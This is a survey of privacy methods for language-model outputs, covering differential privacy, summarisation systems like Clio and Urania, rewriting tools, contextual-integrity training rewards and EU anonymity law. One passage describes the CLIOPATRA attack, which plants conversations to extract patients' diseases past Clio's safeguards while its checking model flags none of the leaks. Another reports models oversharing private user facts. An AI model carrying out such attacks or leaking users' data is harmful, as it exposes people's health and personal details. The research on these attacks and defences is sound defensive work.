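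Using an entity-removal reward to choose between differentially private outputs can break the privacy guarantee. Suppose a differentially private generator has written two invented notes, one set in Ashby and one in Milford. The hospital compares both with Keller's real note, which mentions Ashby, and publishes the one that shares fewer entities with it. It will always publish the Milford note, whereas if she had lived in Milford, it would always have published the Ashby note. A reader who knows the method and the two candidate towns can therefore tell where she lives, and the selection step has no finite ε. The usual remedy is to choose at random, with better-scoring notes more likely to be picked, and to count the ε of that step towards the privacy budget.

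The same applies to reinforcement learning. If the reward compares each output with a private source, every update can carry information from the sources into the policy. To guarantee differential privacy, the developer would have to add noise during training and track the privacy loss, as in the method that follows.

### Training on private records

In ordinary training, a program calculates how each example would change the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and applies the combined change. The DP-SGD method caps each example's contribution and adds random noise to the total, so that no single record can have much influence. The finished model can then write any number of texts without using more of the privacy budget.

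Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, used this approach to generate synthetic notes that hospitals could share in place of real ones. Their system, Term2Note, trains a small language model on 122,000 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, an American collection of hospital records. The system writes each note section by section from lists of medical terms.

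The researchers found that the terms alone could expose someone. More than half of the notes they analysed contained a medical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as medication, over 96% of notes had a unique combination of terms. Term2Note can therefore add noise to the terms too. It then writes several versions of each note and keeps the one that an outside language model scores as most fluent. This selection adds no privacy loss as long as the outside model has not seen the private notes.

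To test usefulness, Wu and colleagues trained a classifier to assign notes to 20 broad groups of diagnoses and tested it on real notes. Its F1 score was 0.57 after training on real notes, and 0.52, 0.55 and 0.52 after training on synthetic notes with ε = 2, 5 and 8. It was 0.49 after training on synthetic notes made without privacy noise. Noise is unlikely to improve the notes, so the test, which used 204 real notes, was probably too small to measure how much the noise reduces their usefulness. Xin and colleagues, however, found that differentially private synthetic text reduced the risk to some extent but was considerably less useful.

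Wu and colleagues also planted five invented sets of personal details in the training data, each repeated 100 times. Without noise, the model reproduced three of the five. At ε = 8 it reproduced none. This is better than the theory guarantees, because the formal privacy budget for all 100 copies of an item together is about 800.

Term2Note's main weakness is clinical accuracy. Two physicians reviewed sample notes that it generated at ε = 5. One found no problems in 45% of the notes, and the other noticed errors such as the stomach drug omeprazole being described as an antibiotic. The privacy guarantee applies to individual notes, so a patient with many notes in the training data gets weaker protection.

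### Summarising many conversations

A finished model can also process private records without training on them. Anthropic does this with Clio, a system that studies how people use its chatbot Claude. According to Anthropic's *Clio* page (2024), the company renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers set questions about each one. The system groups similar answers, drops groups with too few users, and has Claude describe the rest. *Clio* (2024) explains that the prompts tell the model to omit private information, and another model removes any group description that still contains some. None of these safeguards provides a formal privacy guarantee.

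*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with real conversations. The attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and added conversations to the data to manipulate the summaries. They learned the patient's disease in up to 65% of cases, depending on the models that ran the system, compared with 22% by guessing from the known details. The attack was much less effective in larger collections. With Claude models, a version of the attack that answered only when confident succeeded against 26% of targets when the data held 1,000 other chats, and 2% when it held 100,000.

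The model that checks the summaries flagged none of the 163 that had revealed a disease. It gave more than half of them the top mark for privacy, partly because they contained no names or locations, and an entity count would have made the same mistake.

Anthropic regards this kind of attack as possible but impractical. In its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), it points out that an attacker would not know in advance which period a study covers. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling from a very large volume of traffic, and then human review. Specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the group descriptions Anthropic was about to publish, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't cover attackers who plant conversations. The practical risk looks small at Anthropic's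 scale, but Clio's protection depends on the attack staying difficult.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a differentially private counterpart in *URANIA*. Urania groups the conversations with a noisy clustering method and drops groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and a program adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation. By the post-processing rule, that last step adds no privacy loss, however the model behaves.

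Each noisy step has its own privacy budget, including the step that builds the keyword list. The table shows the total of these budgets and what share of the topics found by a version of Clio without formal guarantees also appeared in Urania's summaries.

| Researchers' label | Total ε | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
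| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even Urania's "high privacy" setting could let a 1% suspicion rise to 60% in the worst case, and at that setting most of the topics are missing from the summaries. A language model judge chose the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but its average scores for both the private and non-private summaries were below 1.4 out of 5. Most people also have many conversations, and Urania's guarantee covers only one at a time.

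A newer system, *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), loses much less information. Analysts first list the questions they want answered. A model then sorts each conversation into categories relevant to those questions, and a program publishes a table of invented conversations whose overall statistics resemble those of the real ones. At ε = 1, an AI agent given only this table correctly answered 63% of factual questions about a collection of real chats, compared with 6% using Urania's summaries.

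The comparison favours SHIP because SHIP is designed to answer questions, while Urania is designed for open-ended exploration. The correct answers also came from categories with the same three-level structure that SHIP uses. Still, producing useful statistics at ε = 1 is an advance. SHIP's accuracy was no higher at ε = 10 (59%) than at ε = 1, so noise probably doesn't limit it.

### Rewriting a single text

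When a rewriter processes a single note, there are no other records to help mask the patient's data. Differential privacy therefore requires its output to be almost as likely if the input were any other note, but a useful rewrite must differ from one note to the next.

This conflict is severe. Suppose a rewrite preserves whether the patient had a fall with 99% accuracy. It mentions a fall with probability 0.99 if the patient fell and 0.01 if not. The ratio of these probabilities is 99, so with δ = 0, ε must be at least $\ln 99$, or about 4.6. If the rewrite preserves ten such yes-or-no facts independently, ε must be at least about 46.

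In practice the budgets are often much larger. Mouhammad and colleagues removed entities from flight enquiries, voice commands and hotel reviews. They also tried a program that compresses each text into a list of numbers, adds noise and reconstructs a text from the result. The smallest budget that left the text with "some very basic utility" was ε = 10,000. At that budget $e^{\varepsilon}$ has more than 4,000 digits, so the bound rules out practically nothing.

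Even so, the labels were worse than after plain entity removal. On flight enquiries, the F1 score was 0.55 with noise and 0.95 with entity removal. The program tended to drop uncommon words, and here words like "airfare" showed what the customer wanted. Reducing ε to 3,333 cut the score to 0.23.

Other methods replace words one at a time with random substitutes, favouring words that are similar or fit the context. The guarantee covers each word separately, so it does little to hide a person whom several words describe together. Of the 12 tools in RAT-Bench, TEM, the one that works this way, was the least effective on text with the usual wording.

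Word-level noise can also be dangerous in medicine. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows an invented patient record before and after a method called DP-MLM replaced every word at ε = 25 per word. The patient's methadone treatment became "meth maintenance", and hepatitis C became "Hiv C".

Their own method, DP-IPI, adds noise only where it expects to find indirect identifiers, such as phrases about a patient's family, appearance or criminal history. A detector marks these phrases, and a language model replaces their words at random. The researchers tested it on hospital admission notes already stripped of names and other direct identifiers.

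For the attack, the researchers used a language model to write a short biography of each patient from the original note, and trained a classifier to recognise patients from these biographies. They then tested the classifier on biographies written from the altered notes. Usefulness in the table is the AUC for predicting which medical procedures a patient would undergo, where 50% is no better than guessing.

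| Treatment, with ε = 25 per word | Identified among 500 people | Identified among 50 people | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers removed only | 99.3% | 99.6% | 80.1% |
| Noise on every word | 10.0% | 26.8% | 66.9% |
| Noise on indirect identifiers | 8.0% | 26.0% | 80.1% |
| The same, with light noise elsewhere | 2.5% | 11.2% | 74.2% |

DP-IPI protected patients about as well as adding noise to every word, with almost no effect on usefulness. This is good evidence that indirect identifiers deserve most of the attention, but much weaker evidence about differential privacy, because raising ε from 25 to 100 per word only increased the rates to 12.8% and 26.8%. Most of the protection may therefore come from the detector, and the study doesn't compare DP-IPI with deleting the phrases the detector finds.

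The attack also favours the defence, because the researchers told the model to leave medical information out of the biographies. The attacker therefore never knew anything like Keller's transplant, which DP-IPI might well leave in the note. In a test, the detector missed 63% of the phrases about a patient's circumstances. Baroud and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the words that the method changes. No finite ε covers the whole note, because any difference in the unchanged words is certain to appear in the output.

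### Is a large ε worth having?

The strongest argument for differential privacy is that its guarantee holds even against background knowledge nobody anticipated. Population counts and simulated attackers both require assumptions about the attacker. Anthropic's analysis of the risks for Clio assumes an attacker limited to information that a member of the public could reasonably obtain. Differential privacy's limit on privacy loss stays the same even if the attacker knows everyone else's records, finds new sources years later and uses better models.

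A ceiling near 100% guarantees little, though defenders can reply that actual protection is often much better than the bound. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania at ε = 25, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were right fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the model. At ε = 50, it was between 58% and 100%. The noise clearly helped at ε = 25, but the evidence is from one attack. At such budgets, a developer relies on testing, as with any other method, and can't be sure the protection would hold against untried attacks.

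Critics also object that the loss of utility is uneven. Annamalai and colleagues note that it is often greatest for unusual people and small groups. In Urania, reducing the total budget from 17 to 14 cut the number of summaries by 11% but the share of topics captured by 36%, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation. Some such loss is unavoidable, because a finding based on a few people depends heavily on each of them. For example, a researcher studying falls among transplant patients might lose the data on that group.

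Differential privacy provides a guarantee that no entity count or simulated attacker can when it is applied to statistics about many people, with a privacy budget of 1 or 2 for everything a person contributes. A budget of 25 per word adds little to what we learn from the results of the attack.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning facts about someone through patterns in a population. Suppose a large study, published at ε = 0.1, finds that nearly everyone who attends a certain clinic on Fridays has had a kidney transplant. A neighbour who knows that Keller is one of those patients can infer that she has had one. The study still satisfies differential privacy, because leaving out her record would have made almost no difference to the finding. Anthropic likewise doesn't count inferences about large groups as privacy harms, because the research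 is meant to find such patterns. It makes an exception when a group is so small that membership exposes individuals.

The guarantee also can't help with a text that must be about one person. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork describes differential privacy as a response to the problem of publishing accurate statistics about a set of people, which she says remains even when an organisation fully controls who gets information and for what purpose. A discharge letter to Keller's family doctor instead raises the question of who should get the information and why. The letter has to mention the transplant, and it would be useless if the hospital were almost as likely to have written the same letter about somebody else.

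## When should an output name a person?

Suppose Northfield General uses a model trained on an entity count to write Maria Keller's discharge letter to her family doctor after a fall. A letter with her name, the hospital, the date and the town scores 0, while one that describes her as a 34-year-old woman who runs a bakery scores 1. But the doctor can't tell whose file the second letter belongs in, so nobody may follow up on the fall. Leaving out her name doesn't protect her either, because her doctor already knows who she is.

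Now suppose a local company owns the bakery and employs Keller to run it, and the hospital sends the company the same nameless rewrite. The company recognises her and learns about her transplant. The reward is still 1 because the formula has no term for the recipient.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which dates from 2004, accounts for both cases. It holds that privacy is the appropriate flow of information, which is different from secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine or education. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, set out the five features that describe a flow. Here they are for the two letters:

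| Feature | Letter to the family doctor | Letter to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Northfield General | Northfield General |
| Subject | Maria Keller | Maria Keller |
| Recipient | Her doctor | The company that employs her |
| Type of information | Her fall and her transplant | Her fall and her transplant |
| Terms | In confidence, for her treatment | None that she agreed to |

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) says that changing any one feature can change what people expect, and that nobody can judge a disclosure from the text alone.

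Norms can also require a disclosure that the patient would rather avoid. For example, doctors in the United States must report certain diseases to the authorities to protect other people. An established norm may be unjust, so when an information flow breaks one, Nissenbaum's theory calls for comparing the old practice with the new. The comparison covers who gains and who loses, values such as fairness, and the purpose of the setting.

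### A reward for sharing as well as withholding

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) turned part of this theory into a training reward. They had GPT-4 write 729 cases in which an assistant must send an email or chat message for a user. Each case includes a task, a recipient and personal details, some of which the task requires and some of which the assistant should withhold. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), covers the same work and prints three cases in full. In two of them, the user's name is listed as required because a restaurant or a tutoring centre needs to know who is writing.

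The model first reasons about which details belong in the message and then writes it. If it breaks the required format, the reward is −1. Otherwise,

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

where $A$ is the set of required keywords, $D$ is the set of restricted keywords, and "present" marks those that appear in the final message. The best possible score is 1. GRPO then trains the model on 590 of the cases.

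This is very different from counting entities. Suppose Keller asks the hospital to confirm her admission so that the company will pay her sick leave. The required keywords are "Keller" and "3 March", and the restricted one is "transplant".

| Message to the employer | Entity reward | Lan and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Maria Keller was admitted on 3 March 2026." | 0.5 | 1 |
| The original note | 0 | 0 |
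| The rewrite about a woman who runs a bakery | 1 | −1 |
| "Maria Keller was admitted on 3 March 2026. She has had a donor kidney since she was 19." | 0.5 | 1 |

The new reward ranks the correct message first and the bakery rewrite last. Other systems account for needed details to some extent, as Privacy-R1 does by rewarding better answers, but this reward rewards them directly. The last row is a problem, though, because the message there reveals the transplant and still gets full marks.

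### Results on PrivacyLens

Lan and colleagues tested their models on *PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 493 cases based on US privacy rules, earlier research and suggestions from the public. Each case specifies the five features of a flow of information that would break a norm. In one, John asks an assistant to email his manager, and his calendar shows that he is talking to other companies about a new job. The model being tested reads the simulated emails, notes or calendar entries and writes the final message.

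A second language model judges whether a reader could infer any of the sensitive facts from that message. The leakage rate is the share of cases in which a reader could. Another score, from 0 to 3, measures how well the message does what the user asked.

Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives results for four models. "Prompt" means the model only received instructions to reason about contextual integrity, and "trained" means it also went through reinforcement learning.

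| Model | Leakage: original | Prompt | Trained | Helpfulness: original | Prompt | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training cut leakage by about a third in three of the models and hardly changed their helpfulness. Mistral is the clearest example of why the reward must also credit disclosure. The prompt alone reduced its leakage slightly more than training did, but many of its messages no longer served their purpose. Llama's low leakage is less impressive given that its average helpfulness was close to 1, or "unsatisfactory" on the scale. Lan reports that leakage among Llama's helpful messages alone fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

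*It Takes Two* (2026) independently tested the same reward on seven models and found smaller gains. Leakage on PrivacyLens fell in six models and rose in one, with an average drop of about 4 percentage points, and helpfulness fell in four. These results may understate what the reward can do, because the paper used it as a baseline for a rival method and trained only a small set of added parameters. But they suggest that the first results depended partly on the choice of models and settings.

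*It Takes Two* also tested a model trained only to withhold restricted details. It disclosed fewer of them in its messages, but it also left out more of the information the tasks required. A model trained only to include the required information included more of it but also disclosed more restricted details.

### The reward still looks for strings

Lan and colleagues' reward has the right goal, but it measures success by searching for listed words, much as an entity count does. In one example printed in the paper, a woman called Sophia wants to book a restaurant table for a private event. The restricted keywords include "Diabetes_Management_DrLee", a string copied from her medical notes. A message telling the restaurant that she is diabetic would reveal her condition without containing that string, so the reward would not fall.

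Another restricted keyword in Sophia's case is "private", which GPT-4 took from her chat with a friend. The reward does fall if the assistant asks for a table for a "private event", even though that is what Sophia wants.

In a third case, a professor writes to a colleague about ways to keep students engaged. The restricted keywords are two students' full names. A message about a student who "excels in group discussions but struggles with written assessments" would contain neither name, but a colleague who teaches the same class might recognize the student. All restricted items also carry the same weight, as in an entity count.

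The researchers tried to limit the problem by telling GPT-4 to choose keywords that would be hard to leave out of a message that used the information. This works for a booking reference, but not for an illness, which can be described in many ways. Lan calls the reward "simple and auditable but coarse" and suggests replacing the string search with a trained reward model or a language model judge.

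The PrivacyLens results are good evidence that the models learned more than to avoid keywords, because that benchmark counts anything a reader could infer as a leak. The string search may still have limited what they learned. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained a small model to negotiate for a user without giving away facts such as the user's budget. During training, another language model played the other side and listed the private facts it could infer from each reply. When the researchers dropped this step and checked replies directly against a list of the facts, leakage rose by 22.6 percentage points from an average of 19.0%, much more than the usual difference between their training runs. The test used the same opponent as the training, which favours the full method, but most of that method's improvement remained when the opponent was changed.

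Like inferences, reasons help a model decide which details to include. *It Takes Two* trains a model to imitate its own behaviour after seeing guidance about each case. With one model, 57% of messages included everything required and nothing restricted when the guidance explained why each detail did or did not belong, compared with 45% when it only listed the same details. With another model, the gap was only 4 percentage points.

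### How often do current models overshare?

Models often leak information even when they can correctly answer whether sharing it is acceptable. In the original PrivacyLens tests, GPT-4 correctly answered 97.6% of questions about whether a disclosure was acceptable, but it leaked something in 26.4% of the same cases when it wrote the message itself.

Later models have done better on some tests, but they still leak. Microsoft reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, leaked in 17.4% of cases on part of PrivacyLens, and in 24.3% when it worked with live email and note-taking tools. A checking step that identified the five features of each flow and decided what to withhold cut these rates to 7.3% and 6.7%. The step helped much less in tasks with three tools instead of two, where it cut leakage in the live version from 28.6% to 16.7%.

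Huang and colleagues tested two models released in 2026. The other party could infer 11.3% of the private facts held by Claude Opus 4.8 and 19.3% of those held by GPT-5.5 from a single reply, with the facts weighted by harm. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed the user's budget.

Assistants that remember their users pose another risk, because small leaks add up. A benchmark called CIMemories gives a model more than 100 facts about an invented person and a series of tasks. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that the benchmark labels facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task. For a loan application, income is necessary and medical history is inappropriate. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes the main finding that GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when it did each task five times. Instructions to protect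 privacy didn't solve the problem, because models tended to share everything or nothing.

Shao and colleagues deliberately built cases likely to cause a leak, so these figures don't measure everyday leakage rates. Figures from different benchmarks also aren't comparable. They do show that oversharing remains common enough to be worth training against.

### Whose norms?

The most serious objection to this approach is that somebody has to decide what is appropriate. PrivacyLens covers only general norms in the United States, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that expectations differ between cultures and individuals. Their annotators agreed strongly about which cases were sensitive, but the researchers had set out to collect violations, so this result is weak evidence of agreement on harder cases.

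GPT-4 decided the labels in Lan and colleagues' data. One task was to email the user's family about a friend's new job. Before training, the model's email mentioned that the friend had left the old job because of its long hours. After training, it omitted this. Some people would consider the omission tactful, while others would tell their family and expect the friend not to mind. The researchers checked a random sample of cases by hand and found the labels reasonable, but that check adds only their own judgement to GPT-4's.

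*PrivacyAlign* (2026) collected 3,516 judgements from 599 annotators on 1,350 cases in which models actually leak, and used these judgements and the annotators' explanations to score new outputs during training. The resulting models followed people's expectations more closely. This is a clear improvement on asking one language model, but Shvartzshnaider and Duddu would object that a survey measures preferences, and that a majority can prefer something unjust. They say the same of laws, since photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

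More broadly, they complain that language model researchers borrow the theory's vocabulary but leave out most of its content. They reviewed nine projects, including PrivacyLens. All nine used laws, instructions or opinions in place of norms, and none examined whether the norms were legitimate. One judged appropriateness by counting leaked names and places, which they call highly reductionist. Lan replies that following the theory even partly can make assistants more trustworthy. That seems right for a booking assistant, where few people would defend sending the restaurant a bank reference. The reply is weaker for a hospital or an employer, where the disputed cases matter most.

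None of this is a reason to go back to an entity count. An entity count also encodes the norm that no recipient should ever get a name, which hardly anyone believes.

### An appropriate output can still identify someone

Suppose researchers studying falls among transplant patients ask Northfield General for notes without names, and an ethics board approves. Most people would accept this flow of information. Under Lan and colleagues' reward, the required keywords might be "fall" and "transplant", and the restricted ones "Keller" and "Ashby". The rewrite about the woman who runs a bakery scores 1. If the researchers later quote it in an article, a customer who remembers when the bakery closed could link it to Keller. Under Nissenbaum's theory, this would be a new flow to a new recipient and might well be a privacy violation, but the customer would already know about the transplant.

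Counting the people who fit a text doesn't show whether the text should be shared. The letter to Keller's doctor fits exactly one person, which is the worst possible score, but it is the right letter to send. A disclosure that fits thousands of people can still be harmful. If the hospital told an insurer how many transplant patients live in Ashby so that the insurer could raise prices there, it would identify nobody, but the patients would still have good reason to object.

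A privacy reward therefore has to assess separately whether a disclosure is appropriate and whether it identifies someone. Judging whether it is appropriate requires knowing the recipient and the terms of sharing, which the developer must supply because they are not in the text. The terms for the doctor's letter permit the hospital to identify Keller, so it doesn't matter how many people fit the description. The researchers' copy comes with no such permission, so the reward has to penalise any mention of the bakery, even though the bakery is not on any list of restricted words.

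## What must a defensible privacy evaluation and reward show?

Apart from Safe Harbor's list of identifiers, privacy regulators' main tests for whether data still identifies a person depend on who might get the data and what the recipient could do with it. Regulators mostly designed these tests for tables of records, but a developer can turn them into requirements for a model that rewrites hospital notes.

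### The legal tests of anonymity

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), doesn't cover anonymous data. Recital 26, one of the law's explanatory passages, makes anonymity depend on the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. The law may also change. EU talks on a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus have touched on the definition of personal data, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz.

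Under the draft, an attacker can identify someone without learning their name, by distinguishing them from others in a given context so that somebody could treat them differently. The EDPB gives the example of a street camera showing several people in black suits and several people walking dogs. If only one person in a black suit is walking a dog, the combination of suit and dog identifies them. "The woman of 34 who runs a bakery" works in the same way.

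The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it needn't be zero. A method doesn't count if it is impossible, if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or if the law effectively prevents it. A ban in a contract is weaker than a ban in law, and a recipient who could easily hire a specialist counts as having the specialist's skills. The EDPB also cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. Cheap search agents, like the one Li used on the Anthropic interviews, make it harder to argue that identification would take disproportionate effort.

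The same text can be anonymous for one reader and personal data for another. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from a bank's shareholders and creditors. The SRB had passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data is not automatically personal for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. But the SRB still had to tell the shareholders and creditors who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the SRB when it collected them.

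The EDPB applies this to a hospital that sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. Whether the extracts are personal data for the institute depends on what the institute could do with them. If it is likely to pass them to someone who could identify the patients, they are personal data for the institute too. So if the researchers might quote Maria Keller's note in an article, it matters whether her customers could identify her from it. In an earlier case about a press release, the Court considered what an investigative journalist could find out, because journalists were among the intended readers.

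The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses a test with a more clearly defined attacker, the "motivated intruder". *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) describes the intruder as a competent adversary who can use the internet, public records and AI tools. A tester can imitate this intruder, so the standard is fairly easy to turn into an experiment.

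HIPAA offers US hospitals an alternative to Safe Harbor called expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk is very small that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. The US health department sets no universal figure for "very small", so the expert has to choose one and defend it.

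### The fine against IQVIA

On 23 September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the Italian subsidiary of IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million over a database that IQVIA had called anonymous (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, 2026). The database covered about one million patients of 800 family doctors. According to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026), IQVIA commissioned an add-on to the doctors' software that extracted the records. The doctors got their software subscriptions free, and IQVIA used the data for studies that drug companies requested.

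IQVIA had replaced each patient's name with a permanent code, so years of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests accumulated under that code, alongside the patient's year of birth, sex and location. According to the EDPB's case summary, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the Garante found that this combination made it possible to single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. AOL had made the same mistake when it identified each user by a fixed number.

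Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that IQVIA had a risk assessment based on k-anonymity, which gave a final value of 3 that the company described as low. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling someone out. It instead tested whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something new about them. The EDPB's draft uses similar criteria but is less strict, because a dataset that fails one of them needs further analysis and may still be anonymous.

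IQVIA also relied on the SRB ruling, but the Garante rejected the argument, holding that a company that had designed the whole flow of data was not a mere recipient. The French regulator, CNIL, also rejected an argument based on SRB when it fined IQVIA €5 million over two other databases, as its *Health data* explains.

In a simpler failure, the add-on had not removed names, tax codes and addresses that doctors had typed into the database's free-text fields, and IQVIA had not checked. This directly exposed about 3,370 patients, including health data for about 3,080 of them. They made up only a third of one percent of all patients, so an average across patients would have looked excellent.

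Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company reserves the right to appeal. The case concerned coded records that followed patients for years, so it doesn't settle how regulators would treat a single rewritten note. But it shows that removing names and obtaining a low score may not persuade a regulator.

### Attack scenarios

Specialists in disclosure control usually write attack scenarios before they measure risk. A scenario specifies who might try to identify someone, what they already know, what else they could obtain and what they would gain. Writing it first prevents a developer from using the results to choose an attacker who fails.

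The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes rogue employees, friends, neighbours, journalists, unethical companies, criminals and intelligence agencies. Not all of them are relevant to every release. For a collection of rewritten notes that researchers might quote in public, Northfield General could start with these:

| Attacker | Already knows | Could obtain | Might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist | The region the hospital serves | Business registers, websites, a search agent | Keller's name, fall and transplant |
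| A customer | Keller's trade, and that she was away in early March | Her public posts | Her transplant |
| An old schoolfriend | Her age and her transplant at 19 | News from mutual friends | Her fall |
| A member of the research team | Nothing about her | Every note the hospital has released | Whatever the notes reveal together |

The journalist and the customer would use the bakery to find her, while the schoolfriend would use the transplant. A test that included only the journalist could approve a rewrite that removed the bakery but kept "a kidney transplant at 19".

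Scenarios also determine which population estimate to use. Once the hospital has named the schoolfriend as an attacker, its estimate must take into account the transplant as well as Keller's age and sex.

### Counting people instead of words

An evaluation should report how well each person is protected. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* does this with a benchmark of 675 documents that mention 1,712 people. The experiments used 144 European court judgments and 151 invented online texts. After a tool processed each text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed the people in it and tried to infer 15 kinds of fact about them, such as name, age, occupation and phone number.

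Let $O_i$ be the number of facts that the original reveals about person $i$, and $A_i$ the number that the attacker can still infer. A partly correct answer, such as "California" for Los Angeles, counts as half. For $N$ people, the two scores are

$$\text{collective} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i O_i}, \qquad \text{individual} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(1-\frac{A_i}{O_i}\right)$$

On the court judgments, a detector trained for such documents masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers and 92.3% of the quasi-identifiers, but its collective score was only 33%. GPT-4.1, told to redact listed categories, masked about as much and had a collective score of 67.4%, though the text lost some utility. Two tools with nearly the same entity score can therefore differ greatly in what an attacker can still infer from their output.

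The benchmark also shows that protecting only the main person in a text can leave other people exposed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriter, Staab and colleagues' loop protected 47.2% of the facts about the person who brought the case, but only 36.2% of the facts about everyone in the judgment. The pattern reversed on the online texts, where removing details about the author often protected others too. For example, one rewrite changed "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others".

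These scores measure whether an attacker can infer facts about a person, not whether it can identify them. A person's sex counts as much as a passport number, and many of the facts in a court judgment are harmless. The judgments are public, so the attacking model may have seen them in training. The gap between 99.7% and 33% is good evidence that counting masked words overstates protection, but it doesn't mean an attacker could name two thirds of the people.

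Both scores are averages, which can hide a person with no protection. Suppose Keller's full record also mentions her brother, a bus driver who gave her the kidney. The record reveals eight facts about her and two about him. After a rewrite, an attacker can infer two of hers and both of his, so the brother is fully exposed. Yet the collective score is 1 − 4/10, or 60%, and the individual score is the average of 75% and 0%, or about 38%.

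An evaluation should therefore also report results for the worst-protected people. Similarly, the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. Results by group also help, because exposure can be uneven, as it was between professors and actors in AgentDoxx.

### Testing the attack

An evaluation also needs people whose true identities the testers know. Without them, Wen and Li could only check whether a model kept giving the same name for an Anthropic interview. A hospital has the original notes, so it can mark every guess as right or wrong. But a search agent that types a patient's details into a public search engine would disclose them, so the hospital must be careful how it runs the test.

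The final test should use attackers stronger than the training attacker and built on different models. *Subject-level Inference* repeated its scoring with GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as attackers, and the ranking of the anonymisation methods hardly changed (rank correlation above 0.98). One attacker may therefore be enough to choose between two methods, but not to establish how many people are safe, since different attacks on AURA's rewrites gave different results.

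Testers should give the attacker everything the hospital has released about a patient, because outputs that are harmless on their own can compromise privacy when combined. IQVIA's unchanging code made them easy to combine. If researchers need to follow patients over time, the hospital has to apply the limit to all of a patient's notes together, as if they were one text.

Any estimate of how many people fit a text should be checked against real figures, such as census tables, business registers or the hospital's own counts. Overestimates matter most because they make a text look safer than it is. Suppose the hospital wants at least 20 people to fit each note. If its estimator is often wrong by a factor of five, as BRANCH was, the hospital should require an estimate of at least 100, though even that margin would not cover BRANCH's largest overestimates.

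Grötzner and Tippe tried to build such a threshold into a system that rewrites prompts before they reach an outside chatbot. A language model follows a codebook based on the GDPR. It looks for combinations of details that a motivated intruder could trace to a particular person or organisation, and makes them more general. For instance, it changes "Project Titan" to "a strategic internal initiative". The assumed intruder can search LinkedIn, company registers and social media, but not police records or other private databases.

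The model must estimate that at least five people or organisations fit the result. Grötzner and Tippe chose five because it is commonly recommended in practice and appears in French guidelines for social and employment data. The Hungarian statistical office uses a minimum of three.

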